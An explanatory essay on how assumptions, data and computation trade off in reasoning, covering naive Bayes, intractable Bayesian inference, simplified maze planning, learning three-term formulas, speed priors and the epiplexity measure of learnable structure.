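Because of these complications, the source of a reasoner's error is easier to identify when more time helps than when it doesn't. If a reasoner improves with more time and no new information, some of its error came from computation it had not done. The bus experiments and Kimi K3's results are evidence of this kind. If it doesn't improve, it may have a wrong assumption, lack a fact, use the time badly or make new mistakes as fast as it corrects old ones.

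A better test would vary information as well as time. The information has to be something the reasoner could not have worked out, because telling a chess player the best move would help her even if she only lacked time to find it. If new facts remove an error that extra thinking doesn't, the reasoner was missing information or relying on a bad assumption. The grades task comes close to this design, since the researchers varied both the length of reasoning and the number of examples. An anchoring experiment could vary the penalty for time and tell half of the players that the anchor was chosen at random. Any bias that disappeared with this warning, but not with more time, would come from treating the anchor as a hint.

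## Can assumptions about the world replace computation?

A reasoner can often make up for a shortage of information with more thinking time, or the reverse, even though an experiment can vary the two separately. An assumption about the world may make a long calculation unnecessary, and extra data may let a fast method replace a slow one.

### Treating cues as independent

Suppose a doctor wants to tell flu from a cold by looking at 20 yes-or-no symptoms. The symptoms can occur in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, and a full description of each illness needs a probability for every combination. If the doctor assumes that the symptoms are independent among people with the same illness, she needs only 20 probabilities per illness, one for each symptom. Naive Bayes makes this assumption, and it was the most accurate method in the contest on 20 datasets when the cues were yes-or-no.

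She can then combine symptoms by multiplying. If flu and colds are equally common, and a fever is three times as common with flu as with a cold and a cough twice as common, a patient with both symptoms has odds of six to one in favour of flu, or a probability of about 86%.

The assumption saves memory, computing time and data, so it passes both tests. A doctor with unlimited computation would still benefit from it, because she could never fill in a million entries reliably from her records. A doctor who knew all the true probabilities would not need it to make up for missing data, but it would still save her from storing and searching two enormous tables.

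Assuming that cues are independent causes errors when they overlap. Suppose a doctor lists "has a fever" and "feels hot" as separate symptoms, although every patient with one has the other. Each is three times as common with flu, so starting from even odds, she calculates nine to one (90%) when the evidence supports only three to one (75%). Her diagnosis is the same either way, which helps explain why naive Bayes often classifies correctly even when its probabilities are too extreme. But with enough duplicate symptoms favoring one diagnosis, she would start to make wrong diagnoses.

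### Why approximation is not enough

Exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which is a problem for psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. A common reply is that people only approximate the right answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't solve this.

Their example is the search for the *most probable explanation*, the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most likely given the observations. A mechanic who hears a rattle and sees low oil pressure, for instance, wants the most probable combination of faults. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding one whose probability reaches a fixed level is NP-hard, however low the level.

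This seems to conflict with experience, since psychologists' approximate programs often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these programs do well only on the subset of the theory's inputs for which the computation is easy. They recommend identifying those inputs and restricting the theory to them.

One restriction that works is a limit on *treewidth*, which measures how far a network is from being a tree, in which only one route connects any two points. Suppose 30 yes-or-no variables form a chain, the simplest tree, and each depends directly only on the one before it. They have over a billion combinations of values, but a program can work along the chain and keep, for each value of the current variable, only the most probable explanation that leads up to it. It calculates four products at each of the 29 links, so it needs only 116 products to find the exact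 answer.

The speed here therefore comes from an assumption about the world, and accuracy doesn't suffer as long as the assumption is true. A mechanic who treats a tangled engine as a chain will quickly reach a wrong diagnosis. Kwisthout and colleagues leave it to psychologists to justify the assumption of low treewidth for each kind of problem. They don't claim that the problems people face have low treewidth, and the fact that the assumption makes a model tractable isn't evidence that it's true.

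A restriction that helps exact methods may not help approximate ones in the same way. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference becomes tractable when both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited, but that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation tractable.

### Planning with a simplified maze

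People can also simplify each problem as they meet it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes in which participants moved a dot to a goal. Each maze had walls in the centre and several obstacles, and in the main version everything was visible from the start. A planner could still leave some of the obstacles out of account. Ho and colleagues call the set that she does consider her *construal* of the maze, and they value it as follows:

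value of a construal = U(plan) − number of obstacles considered

U(plan) is how well the plan works in the real maze, where every obstacle is present. Each step loses one point. Considering an obstacle also takes one point off the value, so the net effect is a gain of three points if it leads to a route four steps shorter, and a loss of one point if it makes no difference to the route.

An obstacle can be worth considering even if it is far from the best route. Suppose a short way round on the left is blocked, so the best route goes right. A planner who ignored the block would go left and get stuck, so she has to consider it even though she will never go near it. Ho and colleagues designed a set of mazes around such obstacles, which help distinguish their account from the idea that people notice whatever is close to their path.

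In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and rated how aware they had been of each one. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. After each of the specially designed mazes, 78 people saw two possible obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

Memory might reflect what people saw or where they moved, rather than how they planned. To check, Ho and colleagues had one new group look at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning, and another follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. These groups' answers didn't fully explain what the planners remembered. In another version, people could see an obstacle only by moving the mouse over it, and they were more likely to look at the obstacles the model included.

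The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. The model was one of the two best single predictors on all nine measures. This is good evidence that people leave irrelevant obstacles out of their plans. It is weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim that people balance simplicity and usefulness *optimally*, because choices can closely match a model's predictions without being optimal.

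Ignoring obstacles relaxes a problem, like letting the tiles of the 8-puzzle slide over one another. It is a time-saving heuristic, since the player can already see the whole maze. But she has to decide what to ignore before she has a plan. The model decides by planning with each of the 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, which takes far more work than planning once with the complete maze. Ho and colleagues say that their procedure does not describe what happens in people's minds, and they leave open how people find good simplifications. Perhaps people learn from experience which kinds of obstacle usually matter. In that case, an assumption about mazes would save the computation.

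### Buying speed with data

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job and no debts, or a house and a guarantor, or savings and a long history with the bank. A learner sees the bank's past decisions and the application forms, each with 20 yes-or-no answers, and tries to work out the rule. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a *three-term formula* because it has three groups of conditions, and an applicant must meet all the conditions in at least one of them.

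Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to find a three-term formula that fits a given set of examples. The proof turns another NP-hard problem into a learning problem. Suppose a school must fit its exams into three sessions so that no student has two exams at once. It makes up application forms with one question per exam:

- For each exam, an approved form says no to that exam's question and yes to all the others.
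- For each pair of exams that share a student, a rejected form says no to those two questions and yes to all the others.

If a three-term formula fits these decisions, each exam's approved form satisfies one of the three groups, and the school can put the exam in the corresponding session. Two exams that share a student can't be in the same session, because a group that accepted both of their approved forms would also accept the rejected form for the pair. A fast way to find three-term formulas would therefore give a fast way to make exam timetables.

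The learner can avoid this difficulty by looking for a different kind of rule. If the bank approves anyone who meets conditions A and B, or C and D, or E and F, the same rule can be written as eight requirements, all of which an applicant must meet. Each requirement takes one condition from every pair, such as "A or C or E" or "A or C or F". With 20 questions, there are 9,920 possible requirements that mention at most three answers. The learner starts with all of them and crosses out each one that an approved applicant failed to meet. This method is fast because the learner never has to search through combinations of requirements.

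The drawback is that it may need more examples, because lists of requirements can express many rules that three-term formulas can't, and the data have to exclude those as well. A standard result says that this many examples are enough:

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

N is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For 20 questions, there are at most 3⁶⁰ three-term formulas and 2⁹⁹²⁰ lists of requirements. If ε is 10% and δ is 5%, about 690 examples are enough to learn a three-term formula, but the fast method's guarantee requires about 69,000.

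Unlike the doctor, who saved time by assuming more about the world, this learner saves time by assuming less. The bank's rule does have three groups, and assuming this greatly reduces the amount of data needed, but using the assumption takes too much computation. A learner with unlimited computation would keep the assumption and need only 690 examples.

### Patterns that nobody can find quickly

Sometimes the data are enough to determine the answer, but no known fast method can find it. In the *planted clique* problem, a coin toss for each pair among a million people decides whether the two know each other. Then someone secretly picks 100 people and introduces them all to one another. By chance alone, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else would have about 33 members, so the hidden group is unmistakable once found. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of even 35 people to check.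 The known fast methods work only when the hidden group's size is at least proportional to the square root of the population, which here is 1,000. Many researchers believe that no fast method can find much smaller groups, though nobody has proved it.

A similar gap affects real statistical work. Suppose medical researchers measure 10,000 genes in each patient and want to know whether a small set of genes varies together, which statisticians call detecting a *sparse principal component*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 result by Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet. Some slow methods can detect such a pattern with the fewest patients that could suffice, but any fast method needs more if certain problems like planted clique really are hard. For a set of 20 genes, the known fast methods need roughly 20 times as many patients as the slow ones.

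Too little memory can also increase the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a secret subset of 100 switches controls a light, which is on when an odd number of the switches in that subset are up. A learner who writes down a little over 100 random examples can find the subset by solving equations, but storing those examples takes about 10,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches needs exponentially many examples.

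Whether a researcher has enough data depends on what she can compute. If 300 patients are too few for her fast program but enough for one that would run for a million years, either more patients or a vastly faster computer would solve her problem. Whether to call it a shortage of information or of computation depends on which remedy she is more likely to be able to get.

### A prior that expects the world to be cheap to compute

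An assumption can also be about computation itself. Solomonoff's prior gives short programs more weight, however long they take to run. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposes counting running time as well. Schmidhuber explains on the website Serious Science that all data that take more than about n steps to compute, even by the best general method, together have a prior probability of about 1/n, so data that need more than a million steps share a probability of about one in a million.

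Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study this prior and a close relative with a simpler formula:

S(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ / t, over all programs that output x

L is a program's length in bits, and t is the number of steps the program takes to produce the data x. Without the division by t, the formula would be Solomonoff's prior.

Solomonoff's prior gives a 10-bit program eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. But if the shorter program takes a million steps and the longer one a thousand, the new prior gives the longer one 125 times the weight of the shorter. Schmidhuber's original version squares the penalty for length, which reduces that ratio to about 16.

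Serious Science presents the speed prior as a way to translate resource limits into prior probabilities, but these are the limits of whatever process generates the data, which may differ from the reasoner's own. Someone with a slow laptop could live in a universe that takes enormous computation to run. Schmidhuber supports his assumption by pointing out that most data on an ordinary computer take only a few microseconds to compute. This is good evidence about files on computers but weak evidence about the weather. If true, the assumption would help even a reasoner with unlimited computation, so by the free-computation test it is an assumption about the world and not a way to save time.

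Filan and colleagues show that their prior predicts well in worlds that are cheap to compute. Suppose the best possible predictor, which knows the true probabilities, expects to make E errors in n predictions. The number of additional errors that a reasoner with their prior should expect is at most

2D + 2√(E × D)

where D grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. This holds in any world whose probabilities can be estimated efficiently. If nothing in the world is random, then E is zero and only the first term remains, so the limit merely doubles when the number of predictions rises from a thousand to a million (ignoring constants). Schmidhuber's original version does equally well when nothing is random, but Filan and colleagues could not show that it predicts random worlds well.

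Making these predictions can take a great deal of computation. The best method that Filan and colleagues found for computing their prior takes *doubly exponential* time. With growth like 2^(2ⁿ), one additional observation squares the running time. Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time in general, but only polynomial time when the sequence itself is quick to compute.

They also prove that no efficient method can compute either prior for every sequence, even approximately. If one could, somebody could use it to construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the prior predicts. Since the method is efficient, this sequence would take little computation to produce, so a reasoner using the prior should make very few errors on it. But the reasoner would be wrong about every bit.

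Assuming that the world takes little computation to run doesn't make it easy to predict, because the reasoner still has to consider every program that might be running it and needs little computation. A more specific assumption can help. Filan and colleagues describe a predictor, devised by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time. Its designer has to set limits in advance on how complicated the world may be and how long the world's probabilities may take to calculate, and the predictor can fail in any world that exceeds them.

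### Storing computation by learning

*Amortised computation* is work done once and stored so that later answers take less computation. A chess program can estimate who is winning by searching for a long time from each position, or it can use a neural network trained to predict the results of such searches. Suppose the builder trains the network on a million searches of ten seconds each, which take about 116 days on one processor. If the network gives an estimate in a thousandth of a second, it will have saved that much time after about a million uses.

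Chess has far too many positions for a complete table like the one for the Rubik's cube, so the network has to generalise to positions outside its training data. This requires an inductive bias, even though the rules of chess determine every answer.

The network also depends on an assumption about which positions it will be given. If it learned only from positions in masters' games, its estimates may be poor in a bizarre position that no master would reach. A long search from that position would help, and so would training on more positions like it. The rules of chess don't determine which positions people tend to reach, so the network stores information about chess players as well as the results of its builder's searches.

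DeepMind's program AlphaZero produced its own training positions by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues use it to illustrate a puzzle about information. AlphaZero began with the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both short, and used no human games. After thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, it played better than any person, and its network held megabytes of learned numbers. Yet the standard mathematical theories of information imply that it learned almost nothing, because a short program determines the whole result. That would be true for someone who could run the training instantly, but anyone else would gain much more from being given the network.

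### Epiplexity

To measure what such an observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity*, a contraction of "epistemic complexity". Imagine sending a dataset X to somebody in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that gives a probability to every dataset that might occur. She then uses those probabilities to encode the actual data, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits, so likelier data need fewer bits. The program must run within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises

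|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that might occur. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, and the other term is their *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. (Binz and colleagues trained their networks with a similar penalty.)

A million tosses of a fair coin have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can describe the probabilities. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has hardly any of either. English text has a good deal of both, because a program needs a lot of structure to predict it well and will still often be wrong about the next word.

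The time limit has its clearest effect on *pseudorandom* sequences, which computers produce by stretching a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. Suppose a generator stretches 256 bits into a million. With unlimited time, an observer could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, find the one that matches the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest. In the usual sense, the sequence contains only 256 bits of information. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the sequence's entropy is almost the full million bits and its epiplexity is close to constant. The proof assumes that some generators produce output that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

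Nobody can search through all programs to measure epiplexity, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. Their simple method adds up how far the prediction error was above its final level throughout training. If a network needed 8, 5, 4 and 3 bits to encode four successive items and 3 is its final level, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 8 bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the error never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. A more rigorous method, which trains one network on samples from another, typically takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimates are usually several times higher, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

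One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The network received a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low |
| 30 | As high as possible | None detected |
| 54 | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither a rule's length nor its computation determines how much there is to learn.

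Under rule 54, small patterns called gliders travel along the row and collide in regular ways. With limited computing, the best networks predicted the final row directly, and Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned about such patterns. Above a certain amount of computing, a network that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped. This network had probably learned the rule itself and no longer needed the patterns. The rule already implies everything about gliders, so knowing how they behave is a time-saving heuristic, even though it resembles a fact learned by observing nature. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computing usually reveals more structure.

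They also trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final board is harder than the reverse, and the board-first order gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from that order were better at judging who was ahead and just as good at solving chess puzzles. In another comparison, ordinary web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images looked random.

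Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, not whether that structure will be useful for a particular task. The estimates also depend on the networks and on how well researchers tune the training, and they would be too high if there were a much shorter program that no network finds. The paper proves only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, and it doesn't identify an example. Logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth that real data seem to show.

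### When structure looks like noise

An observer that can't break a pseudorandom generator can't tell its output from coin tosses. In either case, it should give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, just as a good reasoner gives a distant digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7. The observer therefore can't tell whether it is missing computation or information.

The free-computation test still separates the generator from the coin, because unlimited computation would let the observer predict only the generator. Telling the observer the seed would also help, but only by saving computation, since the bits it had already seen were enough to determine the seed.

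Knowing the rule behind the data is not always enough for a limited observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. This happens only when the learner has time to run the code. An observer who knows rule 54 but can't compute 48 steps of it still needs to learn about gliders, and having a pseudorandom generator's code doesn't help an observer who lacks the seed.

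Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, distinguish the structure in an environment from the structure that a limited observer can see. They measure the first by how much a learner's memory reveals about the hidden variable that generates the learner's experience, such as a generator's seed. Choosing that variable is straightforward in a simulation, but they acknowledge that complex real environments may have no single correct choice.

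A trader who can't predict a share price's movements therefore can't be sure whether they are random or follow a pattern that her computer is too slow to find. If a faster computer finds no pattern either, both explanations remain possible.
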